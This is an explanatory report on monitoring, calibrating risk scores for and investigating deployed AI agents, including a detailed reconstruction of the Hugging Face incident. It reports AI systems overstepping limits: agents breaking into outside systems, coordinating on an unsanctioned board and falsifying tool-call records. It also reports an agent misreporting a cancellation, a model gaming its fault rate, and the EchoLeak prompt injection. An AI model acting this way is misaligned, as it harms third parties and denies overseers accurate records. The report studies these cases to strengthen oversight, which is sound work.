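Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. Suppose four equal-sized groups of sessions, ordered from lowest to highest score, have observed shares of bad sessions of 1%, 4%, 2% and 10%. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both 3%. It can fit any rising pattern, but with few bad sessions it will also fit chance variation. Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression makes a score much better at ranking sessions. Platt scaling keeps their order (if *b* is positive), while isotonic regression can create ties.

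*NEXUS* (2026) tried both on a score given to agents' plans before they run, and Platt scaling cut the ECE by a factor of about 6.5. The plans were synthetic, and only about 60 were used to fit the curve and 64 to test it, so the improvement could be quite different with real plans.

Test sets also tend to contain far more bad sessions than real traffic. As *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) notes, the link between a predicted probability and the observed rate changes when the mix of outcomes changes. If the analyst knows both base rates, there is a simple correction:

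new odds = old odds × (odds of a bad session in real traffic / odds in the test set)

A score of 90% means the odds that a session is bad are 9 to 1. If half of the test sessions were bad but only 20 in 100,000 real ones are, the odds for a real session with the same score are about 9 × 0.0002 = 0.0018, or a probability of about 0.18%. This assumes that bad sessions look the same in testing and in real use, which may not be true if the test faults were planted.

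A language model's stated confidence can't replace calibrating and testing the risk score. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested 14 models as judges and found overconfidence, though it didn't test them on agents' transcripts. In one of Mohammadi's sessions, the agent falsely claimed to have cancelled a subscription. Qwen went through every step and reported no fault, with a confidence of 0.92.

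Calibrating a risk score for deployed agents means checking the scores against what reviewers found in real sessions, and no company appears to have published data from such a check. Anthropic's ratings of a million tool calls, for example, are meant mainly for comparison. Dutta and Moharir write that labels such as "elevated" still need calibration, ideally by human security reviewers. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proposes a method for calibrating the risk of whole agent runs, but leaves tests on production traffic to future work. Until someone publishes such data, customers have no good reason to read a vendor's score of 80 as an 80% probability of any outcome.

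### Choosing a threshold

With calibrated probabilities, a deployer can decide which sessions to review by comparing costs:

review if probability × avoidable loss > cost of review

Suppose a review costs $5. If the shop can usually recover half of a $360 overpayment, the avoidable loss is $180, and the shop should review any session with more than a 5/180 = 2.8% chance of such an error. For a deleted customer database, where a quick response might save $50,000, the threshold is 0.01%.

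A review can save the money only if the loss is still avoidable. Even if it isn't, the review may prevent the same error from happening again, and the shop should count that benefit too.

Low precision can also be acceptable under this rule. Reviewing all 1,018 flagged sessions in the base-rate example costs $5,090 and finds 18 bad ones, or about $283 each. That is well worth spending to find a session in which the agent deleted a database, but not one in which it mistakenly refunded $40. Axelsson's warning still applies, because reviewers who see 56 false alarms for every bad session may stop reading carefully, which would lower the sensitivity.

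If the shop can review only 200 sessions a month, it should start with those that have the highest expected avoidable loss. When losses are similar, only the ranking of the risk scores matters. *STARS* (2026), which scores an agent's requests to use a skill, found that settings that surfaced more high-risk cases within a fixed review budget could worsen calibration. A deployer with a fixed budget might accept worse calibration in exchange for finding more of these cases, but one that uses the cost rule shouldn't.

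### When to recalibrate

Calibration is worth checking again when the agent gets a new model, new tools or new users, or when the reader or its rubric changes. A new model may make mistakes that the score wasn't built to detect, and a new tool can make a familiar action more harmful. New users can change the base rate even if the agent behaves as before.

Updating the software that runs a model can change a reader's verdicts, even when the model stays the same. After such an update, Mohammadi reran the reader that was given only the request and reply, using the same model and sessions. A separate check showed that a small change to the answer format had no effect. The reader repeated only 289 of its 400 verdicts, and the number of clean sessions it flagged fell from 33 to 23. The reader that checked every step was much more stable, with 392 verdicts unchanged.

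To notice gradual changes, the shop can have people read a random sample of sessions every month and compare their findings with the scores. If the probabilities for 500 sampled sessions add up to 10, reviewers should find about 10 bad ones. If the sessions are unrelated, the number would usually fall between 4 and 16, so finding 22 would be a strong sign that the score now understates the risk.

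An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one look at the data, so someone who checks it every day will eventually see a false signal. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of 3,000 sessions and recalculated the interval after each session. The interval contained the true rate at every look in only 54% of the streams. They recommend a confidence sequence, a wider interval designed for continuous checking, which contained the true rate at every look in 99.5% of the streams. Its guarantee holds only while the agent stays the same, so the shop has to start a new sequence whenever it updates the agent.

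## From findings to recommendations and action

A calibrated score helps the shop decide which sessions to review, but not what to change. An engineer who learns that the agent refunded $400 instead of $40 could rewrite its instructions, cap the payment tool, take the agent offline or close the ticket. A recommendation should give her enough information to choose among these options and a way to check later whether her choice worked.

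### The parts of a recommendation

Here is an invented recommendation for the refund session:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | In session s-7731, the agent paid $400 on an approval for $40 |
| Evidence | Event 5 (approval for $40), event 6 (payment of $400), ledger entry P-90417 |
| Cause | Known: the payment tool accepts any amount, whatever the policy check allowed. Unknown: why the agent entered $400 |
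| Proposed change | Make the payment tool refuse any refund above the approved amount, and any refund over $100 without a person's approval |
| Owner | The engineer responsible for the payment tool |
| Deadline | A $100 cap on the agent's account today, with staff paying larger refunds by hand; the full check within seven days |
| Test | In a copy of the system, repeat events 1 to 5 and request $400: the tool must refuse. Fifty ordinary refunds, ten of them over $100 with approval, must still go through |

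The proposed change works whatever made the agent enter the wrong amount, so the shop needn't wait until someone has found out.

A month without overpayments would be a much weaker test. September had one overpayment in 2,262 payments with a logged amount. If the shop changed nothing, another month with as many payments would still have about a 37% chance of having no overpayments.

Ma and colleagues require their auditor model to give evidence for each failure and state the minimum conditions that a repair must meet. Their format has no owner or deadline because a second model starts on the repair immediately, but a company needs both.

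The evidence can often be short. *VERSE* (2026), which describes a system for improving the software around an agent, cut failed runs down to the steps needed to reproduce the failure. The median failed run had 129 steps, of which 8 were enough to make the same tests fail again.

### Establishing the cause

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a live customer-service agent that handles refunds and complaints for a food-delivery company in seven regions. Before anyone changes the agent, a separate language model assigns each confirmed failure to one of five causes:

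| Cause | Evidence sought | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model's decision | The error recurs with the same context and working tools | Train the model on a corrected version |
| Instructions or policy | The text is wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | Rewrite it |
| Tool or harness | Data in the wrong format, or a request sent to the wrong place | Repair the software |
| The reader | The verdict lacks support, or reviewers disagree | Recalibrate the reader and discard the label |
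| Infrastructure | A timeout, missing file or failed write | Restore the service; draw no conclusion about quality |

The system replays the session where it can, varying the model, the instructions and the tools separately to find the cause. If it can't isolate one cause, it records several or "unknown". Without this step, the company might train the model to work around a broken tool. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the attributions are correct.

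Other results suggest that many automatic attributions are wrong. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), an ordinary language-model judge identified the right type of failure in 18–21% of cases. A method that first turned each trace into a structured graph raised this to 42–46%. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 did the judging, and newer models may do better.

The earliest error in a log isn't always the cause of the failure. *AgentRx* (2026) gives an example in which an agent couldn't open some documents at step 3, recovered, and failed later for a different reason. Repairing step 3 wouldn't have prevented the later failure. An unsuccessful repair also doesn't prove that the diagnosis was wrong. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) found that repairing the true cause may leave the final answer wrong, because a later step still carries the corrupted data.

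One failed session may also be a random slip. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) warns that if developers add an instruction after every failure, the instruction file grows endlessly and fills with contradictory rules. The shop should therefore look for the same error in other sessions before it rewrites the agent's instructions. But one case is enough to justify fixing a missing payment cap, because anyone can confirm that it is missing by inspecting the tool.

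### Choosing an action

| Action | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Remove a permission | No use over a period long enough to include rare tasks, and the owner's confirmation that nobody needs it |
| Add an approval | Errors that a person could spot from the approval screen, and an estimate of the daily number of requests |
| Cap an amount | The range of legitimate amounts |
| Repair a tool or instruction | A cause that someone has reproduced or can see directly |
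| Suspend the agent | Signs that serious harm is continuing or could recur before a repair, even if nobody knows the cause |
| Notify those affected | Which people the error affected, and how |
| Do nothing | An expected loss below the cost of any change, and a date for looking again |

The logs often show how much work a recommended change would add. In September, 61 of the agent's 2,280 refunds were above $100, about two a day, and 60 of them already had a person's approval. Enforcing the $100 approval limit would therefore add almost no work. Requiring approval for every refund would mean about 76 requests a day, and a person approving that many nearly identical requests may stop reading them.

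The shop can reverse a suspension within minutes, so it can suspend the agent on weaker evidence than it would need for deleting an account. It can also suspend only part of the agent, such as its access to the payment tool. The agent could then still answer questions about late parcels while staff handle refunds.

Notification needs more than a statistical estimate. The shop can write to the customers in September's 19 confirmed cases of misinformation. To find the estimated 170 or so others, it would have to read the rest of the month's sessions. (The law sets deadlines for some notifications, which a later section covers.)

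Doing nothing is reasonable for a harmless breach of procedure, but the organization should record the decision and the reason. Otherwise the next reviewer who finds the same thing will repeat the review.

### Permissions granted minus permissions used

Security engineers try to give each account only the permissions it needs, a principle called least privilege. Logs offer a simple way to approach it:

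unused permissions = permissions granted − permissions used during the period

For the shop's agent in September, the result would include deleting customer records.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a tool called IAM Access Analyzer that does this calculation for users and roles, which are identities that software such as an agent can take on. According to AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*, the version in its security dashboard compares permissions with 90 days of recorded activity and re-evaluates its findings every 24 hours. Customers can't change the 90-day period there, but they can in the analyzer itself, where 90 days is the default.

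Since June 2024 the tool has also recommended actions. According to AWS (2024), it links to the page for deleting an unused role or password, and drafts a narrower policy for an account that uses only some of its permissions. It can't draft one in some cases, such as when a user belongs to a group. InfoQ (2023) reported that at launch the tool could detect unused access to any AWS service, but could track individual actions in only 200 of them.

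A short period makes rare but necessary permissions look unused. Suppose the shop's agent has to delete a customer's record on request about once a year. If such requests arrive at random, the chance of seeing none in 90 days is e^(−90/365), or 78%. The tool would probably list the permission as unused, and if the shop removed it, the next request would fail. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one use, the shop would need about three years of logs, and few agents stay the same for that long.

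Somebody therefore has to know what the permission is for. Sonrai Security's *Is AWS Access Analyzer a Solution for Unused Identities?* gives the example of an unused role that might be essential for setting up servers in an emergency. Sonrai, which sells cloud-security software, says such doubts lead security teams to leave findings unaddressed. AWS's tool doesn't remove anything by itself, which Sonrai's *Why IAM Access Analyzer Tells You About Unused Permissions* attributes to caution about breaking a customer's working system. If a deployer lets the agent request a removed permission when it needs it, with a person's approval, a mistaken removal causes a delay instead of a failure.

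The method can also keep permissions that should be removed or limited, because it treats every use as legitimate. In session s-7731, the agent used its power to pay more than $100 without approval, so a comparison of permissions granted and used would keep that power. The comparison wouldn't suggest a cap either, since it records that the agent issued refunds but not their size.

### How much people can review

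Reviewing the 1,018 flagged sessions in the base-rate example at ten minutes each takes about 170 hours. That is roughly a month's work for one person, and more than nine hours for each of the 18 bad sessions found. Adding the second reader from that example would cut the total review time to a little over four hours, but two more bad sessions would go unnoticed.

Security teams have long struggled with too many alerts. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. The burnout figure doesn't show how many real alerts a tired analyst misses, so a deployer can't use it to set a daily limit on alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend concentrating monitoring where the stakes are high, so that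 an agent that checks loan applications is monitored more closely than one that summarises meetings.

A reviewer with too many alerts may also start accepting whatever the machine recommends. Psychologists call this automation bias and have documented it among pilots and doctors. Nobody appears to have published measurements of it among people who review agents' logs.

Some evidence suggests that reading a recommendation isn't enough to judge it. In *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026), 12 experts rated 23 findings about a spreadsheet agent, taken from reports by two automatic systems. The two systems' average ratings were almost identical, 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5, and the experts barely agreed (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Yet engineers who worked from the first system's report improved the agent almost twice as much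 as those who worked from the second's.

The shop can log whether its reviewers open the cited events before they approve a recommendation. It can also test them by mixing in a few recommendations whose evidence doesn't support them. If reviewers approve most of those, their approval adds little protection.

### Whether diagnosis improves later runs

An agent may succeed after a repair simply because it had another try. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, reran 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, and 39 of them failed at least once. They then tried to repair 536 failed runs of web tasks by three multi-agent systems:

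| Method | Attempts allowed | Runs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again with no changes | 3 | 6.90% |
| Ask the agents to reflect on their failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Have a separate critic review the answer | 3 | 3.73% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Intervene at a step with visible symptoms, with advice to match | 1 | 20.15% |

General advice did no better than starting again, while evidence about a particular step roughly tripled the repair rate. Four in five runs still failed. The most successful method changed both where the intervention happened and what advice was given, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. All runs used one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

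Some of the apparent repairs weren't real. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. In a plain rerun, the agent gave the accepted answer, 30%, but said it had relied on general weather patterns because it couldn't find the records.

Deployers want to improve future sessions, not just rescue one failed run. Manglik and colleagues ran a test closer to that goal. They gave professional engineers an automatically generated report on the spreadsheet agent's traces and 90 minutes to modify the agent, then ran the modified agent on new tasks. Its success rate rose from 27.0% to 57.4% with the report from their own system and to 43.2% with a rival system's report. Each group had six engineers. No group worked without a report, so the study can't show how much the engineers would have improved the agent without one.

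An automated version of the experiment did include that comparison. A coding agent that received the reports raised the success rate on new spreadsheet tasks from 41–44% to 84%, and one that received neither reports nor traces raised it to 78%. Most of the improvement therefore came without any logs, and in one of the two trials the reports made no difference. On a harder set of professional tasks, the eight engineers with the new reports raised the rate only from 19.44% to 20.49%, a gain of about one and a half tasks out of 144.

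Recorded traces can matter more than diagnosis itself. In *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026), a repair process with no diagnosis reached 91.6% accuracy. A process that diagnosed each error without the recorded trace reached slightly less, 90.5%, while diagnosis with the trace raised accuracy to 94.5%.

Ma and colleagues repaired the workflow around the agents instead. In one case, an agent had given restricted staff data to someone who wasn't allowed to see it, because another agent had passed on the request. The repair passed the requester's permissions along with the request. The researchers tested five such repairs in 20 new runs each, and the target failure occurred in 3 of the 100 runs. The 100 runs used for diagnosis had 44 failures, but that isn't a fair baseline because the researchers had selected those runs to include failures. With only 20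 runs per repair, zero failures is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

The new audits reported 30 other problems in the repaired workflows. A retest should therefore check for other faults as well as the original one. *CUADebug* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, separately counts runs where a repair removes the original error but a new critical error appears.

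The evidence closest to ordinary business use comes from Jiang and colleagues. Over five rounds of diagnosis and retraining, the share of conversations with a confirmed fault fell from 6.42% to 1.97% (about 36 to 11) on a fixed set of 559 simulated cases. Among real customers, satisfaction went from 4.6 percentage points below that of the existing GPT-5.4 agent to 1.7 points above it, though the 1.7-point lead could be due to chance. Engineers also changed the harness between rounds, so the improvement can't be attributed to diagnosis alone.

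Repairs need testing on the agent that will use them. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, chose repairs for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by checking which ones helped a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. In a simulated household, the gain in the small model's chance of success was 25 percentage points smaller than when repairs were chosen by testing on the small model itself. In a simulated online shop, the gain in reward was 0.07 smaller on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing repairs by testing on a retrained version of the small model was even worse, reducing the original model's gain by 55 to 60 points. The models are old, but the result is a good reason to retest earlier repairs after every model update.

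### When a low score becomes the goal

One of Jiang and colleagues' experimental models had a fault rate of only 1.88%, lower than that of the version they deployed, but it completed only 15.1% of its tasks, compared with 95.17% before the training. Although nobody had asked it to, the model handed each conversation to a human in the first turn, so it made few decisions that could be wrong. A company that looked only at the fault rate would have chosen a model that failed to complete most of its tasks.

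Jiang and colleagues avoid this by averaging the percentage of tasks completed with 100 minus the fault rate. The useless model scores 56.61 and the deployed one 96.07. A gain on one measure can still offset a loss on the other, so a deployer might prefer to set a minimum for each.

Rewards can also make agents behave worse. When Ma and colleagues put simulated service agents under stronger pressure to meet performance targets, the agents gave customers larger credits and checked the payment history less often.

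Teams can also lower a score without reducing the risk. If the shop paid a bonus for low average risk, the agent's developers could split a $300 refund into three of $100, stop logging arguments, or label more findings as expected behaviour. They could also archive findings about unused permissions, which removes the findings from AWS's list but leaves the permissions in place. This needn't be dishonest, since a team under pressure may believe that most findings are false alarms.

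Outcome checks limit this because they use records that the team can't easily change. The shop can compare the risk score with each customer's total refunds in the payment company's ledger, which stay the same when one refund is split into three. It can also compare the score with complaints and with the share of conversations that staff had to take over.

Random review covers faults that don't appear in those records. Jiang and colleagues split their reviews among high-scoring conversations, conversations near the threshold, and a sample of low-scoring or rare ones. They also hide the agent's version and earlier quality scores from the language models that judge the conversations.

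The random sample has to be large enough to reveal a change. In October, the shop estimated that 290 of its 12,000 sessions were bad, 180 of them with high scores. Suppose a change in the agent's wording then makes the reader miss half of those 180. Confirmed high-scoring cases fall to 90, which looks like a large improvement, but the bad sessions among the rest rise from 110 to 200. A random sample of 600 of the remaining sessions would contain about ten bad ones instead of six, a difference that could easily be chance. Over six months of such samples, the total would be about 61 instead of 34, which is too large a difference to dismiss.

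## Reconstructing incidents from logs

When a review or a complaint reveals something serious, someone has to find out what happened and why. The transcript of the $400 refund shows the payment, but not whether the model's developer had just released a new version or an engineer had changed the payment tool the week before.

### What an investigator needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, which trace an accident through a chain of causes. They sort the causes into three categories:

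- System factors come from how a developer built the agent: its training data, learning methods, standing instructions and the code around the model.
- Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an unclear task, a tool with too many privileges, or a web page with false or malicious text.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent handled its input. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly, or carry out a good choice badly. The term doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person.

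Most incidents have causes in more than one category, and each cause calls for a different repair. If the refund agent misplaced a decimal point, it made an execution error. The missing cap on the payment tool was a contextual factor, which the shop could fix without knowing anything about the model.

Investigators need three kinds of information to test such explanations. Some of it is too sensitive for a routine report, so the paper separates what a report should include from what developers and deployers should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

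| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that reveal nothing private | Complete inputs and outputs of every model and other component, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version, settings such as the random seed, links to public documentation | Training methods and data, safety measures, and a record of what changed in each version |
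| Tools | Name, version, what the agent can do with the tool, whether it needs a login | What the agent tried, what came back, how it got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues also want developers to give investigators secure access to the model itself, so that they can rerun the session.

EchoLeak was a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email make the assistant disclose confidential data. Public information doesn't show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's own or recognised that they came from someone else and followed them anyway. Clearer labelling of outside text would address the first problem, while the second would need different training. Copilot's recorded reasoning might show which happened, if it is accurate. Public incident databases seldom contain such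 records because they rely on news articles and voluntary submissions.

### The Hugging Face transcripts

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed public example so far of an incident reconstructed from agents' transcripts.

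Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another on an unsanctioned message board.

The three investigators had about 140 working hours over six days, too few to read all 1,300 transcripts. At 40 minutes each, the slower pace in the TRAIL study, that would have taken almost 870 hours. Most of the transcripts were also very long, often many millions of tokens. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied.

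METR concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. They seemed to be looking more for information about how the test was scored than for its solutions.

The evidence for these conclusions varies in strength. The team could count the messages directly in a stored copy of the board. For motives, it relied on an AI reader that labelled 100 agents. The reader found that 97 were interested in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or other agents' work, and it judged scoring to be the main motive for about 60%. The team had no time to check these labels carefully. The finding that agents knew they were out of bounds rests partly on automated checks of only 10 to 30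 transcripts.

### Selection and missing records

For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search tends to miss agents that saw the message board but didn't join the attack, so it can't give a reliable participation rate. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for contact with the main board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. Participation was also high in this broader set, where over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it.

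To estimate how much was still missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 barely supports that figure, since even finding all 100 messages would be compatible with up to 3% missing. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, which lowered the estimated coverage to a little over 90%.

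The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available. The team estimated them itself and checked the estimates against exact times for 20 tool calls. Several of the report's charts depend on these estimates, which would have been unnecessary if the transcripts had included a timestamp for every event.

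### Mistakes by the AI readers

One of the AI readers left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain, because the analysis was often as hard to follow as the transcripts.

The readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they read about. One described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. When the team asked a second reader to review the episode, it said the first reader might have overstated the concern, since other agents had approved the change.

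GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. A reader from another company would have reduced this risk, although OpenAI might have been reluctant to share raw reasoning outside the company.

METR says it is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. It calls its answers preliminary but stands by its main claims.

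### Falsified entries

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified entries, in which a recorded tool call didn't match what had run. METR thinks the true share is somewhat higher, because its automated search missed several cases that the team knew about.

Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test that affected a few entries in a long transcript, so the 7% figure doesn't mean that 7% of the evidence was false. But a skilful falsification would look like an ordinary entry, so the absence of visible tampering in the other 93% doesn't prove that they are accurate. METR argues that if agents had falsified records on a larger scale, it would have expected to find some cases of moderate severity, and it found none. This argument is reasonable but indirect, so an investigator should check any important tool call in this dataset against another record.

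OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, appears to contradict METR. It states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI means that nobody altered the logs after they were stored, since an entry can already be false when it is stored. But OpenAI's report doesn't discuss METR's 96 cases, and METR hadn't seen that report before publication, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

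### What each company's records showed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected the attack to OpenAI. The company had used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. A deployer should choose and test a model it can run on its own hardware before an incident.

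Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline, which *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside system they had been using. It reconstructed the actions by matching those logs with its own platform records. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also contributed to this account, so the two companies' published versions aren't fully independent.

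| Question | What Hugging Face could establish | What OpenAI's records added |
|---|---|---|
| Who did it? | An autonomous agent system; model unknown on 16 July | Two OpenAI models, mainly an unreleased one |
| When did it begin? | First recovered action on 9 July | Related behaviour since 20 April |
| Why? | Inferred that the agents wanted test solutions | The agents' tasks and recorded reasoning |
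| Were there warnings? | Not visible from outside OpenAI | Alerts on 27 June and 5 July |

The companies connected OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach affected its data. On 19 July, a separate alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their agents, and the next day the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the breach. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the account holding the files during its investigation.

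These matches were possible because both companies had recorded the same credentials, server name and account. An internal session number would not have helped, because Hugging Face had never seen it. Deployers should record which outside accounts and credentials an agent uses, along with their own identifiers. They can store a keyed fingerprint of each credential rather than the credential, so that someone who steals the log can't use the credentials.

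OpenAI's records also show that someone had noticed a problem before the attack. After the alert on 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, a second alert led them to a serious compromise of an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the agents' messages to one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs, and more logging alone wouldn't have fixed that.

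OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, and says the expanded system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI expanded it after learning what to look for, so this is weak evidence that the system would catch a different kind of incident.

Its records do offer evidence about the cause. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Ezell and colleagues would call tasks that may have been impossible a contextual factor. But OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. An agent stuck on an unsolved task may have used more of its budget, so the percentages don't show how much each factor contributed.

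The two reports of 26 August differ on some details, though both draw on the same company's records. METR writes that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July. OpenAI writes that it found 14, at 09:41. The difference hardly affects the overall story, but Hugging Face would need the right number to know which accounts to secure.

### Incidents found months later

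In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three breaches by its models, dating back to April. To judge a disclosure like this, an outsider needs to know which past sessions the company still had records of, what it searched for, and how many of the results a person read. The search may have missed other breaches.

The change in METR's dataset shows how much the search terms matter. A search for signs of an intrusion produced about 285 transcripts, while a search for contact with the message board produced 1,196. OpenAI searched millions of recorded runs after the incident and says hindsight made it better at finding similar behaviour. A company that learns of a new kind of failure should therefore search its old records for it, including those it has already searched for other problems.

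OpenAI's agents accessed an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September, exactly 12 weeks after the access. At least six of those weeks passed before OpenAI knew, and between 10 and 40 days more before it reported the incident. A timeline should give all three dates, because better monitoring could shorten the first delay and a faster decision the second. (A later section covers legal deadlines.)

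Both cases depend on how long a company keeps its logs. Ezell and colleagues describe a 2025 Anthropic policy of keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. If OpenAI had kept the June records for only 30 days, it would have deleted them by 18 July. An extension for detected violations helps only if someone detects the violation before the logs are deleted. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend longer storage from the start for agents that handle money, use people's accounts or do other work where incidents are likely or severe. A company may also keep records of internal tests longer than customers' conversations, since the privacy objections are weaker.

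### Who gets to investigate

In late July, METR called for independent researchers to lead, or at least closely review, investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access it wants. At OpenAI, METR received some of it:

| Access METR called for | Access it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the activity |
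| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, which OpenAI said were unredacted, with some gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching training data for similar behaviour | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did much better than they could explain why the models were inclined to do it. OpenAI reports that similar behaviour increased during training, which would make training an important system factor, but no one outside OpenAI has checked this.

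OpenAI also set the investigation period, 26 June to 13 July, although its records of related behaviour go back to April. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in METR's private report, and removed details of how the research model was trained and used.

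One objection to these terms is that a company under investigation shouldn't decide what the investigators may examine or publish. METR accepted the computing credits but no payment. It acknowledges that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, the investigators worried that a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. METR also states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to take that on trust, but the investigators did see the unredacted material.

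Developers have reasons for some of these limits. OpenAI cited intellectual property for most of the redactions that METR explains. It had also deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Restarting a model that had just taken part in an attack is risky. Logs may also contain users' private data, credentials and details of flaws other companies haven't fixed yet.

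Such concerns are a better reason to control access than to leave out whole subjects. Ezell and colleagues propose that investigators work with sensitive models on the developer's premises, with technical support. Investigators could search training data in the same way and publish only the results. A developer could also agree on the terms with an outside investigator before any incident, when neither side knows which restrictions would be convenient.

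Voluntary access still depends on the company's consent, whereas a prosecutor could demand records that the company would prefer to withhold. Schneier, a security expert, asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But a prosecutor would be looking for evidence of a crime, which may not explain how training produced the behaviour. METR's arrangement was better suited to investigating the role of training, even though the agreed scope excluded it. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but extended access twice after the investigators raised questions about how it had selected the transcripts and what was missing from them.

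## What the law requires, and what privacy limits

METR could read OpenAI's transcripts because OpenAI had kept them and agreed to share them. A law can require a company to do both, but as of October 2026 few laws make a deployer record what its agent does. The European Union's logging rules start in December 2027 and cover only some agents. The new American AI statutes mainly require the developers of the largest models to report incidents. European privacy law already applies to almost every log that identifies a customer or an employee.

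### Logging under the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern systems it classes as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the deployer from the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A shop that commissions its own agent is both provider and deployer.

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically |
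| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to a national authority |

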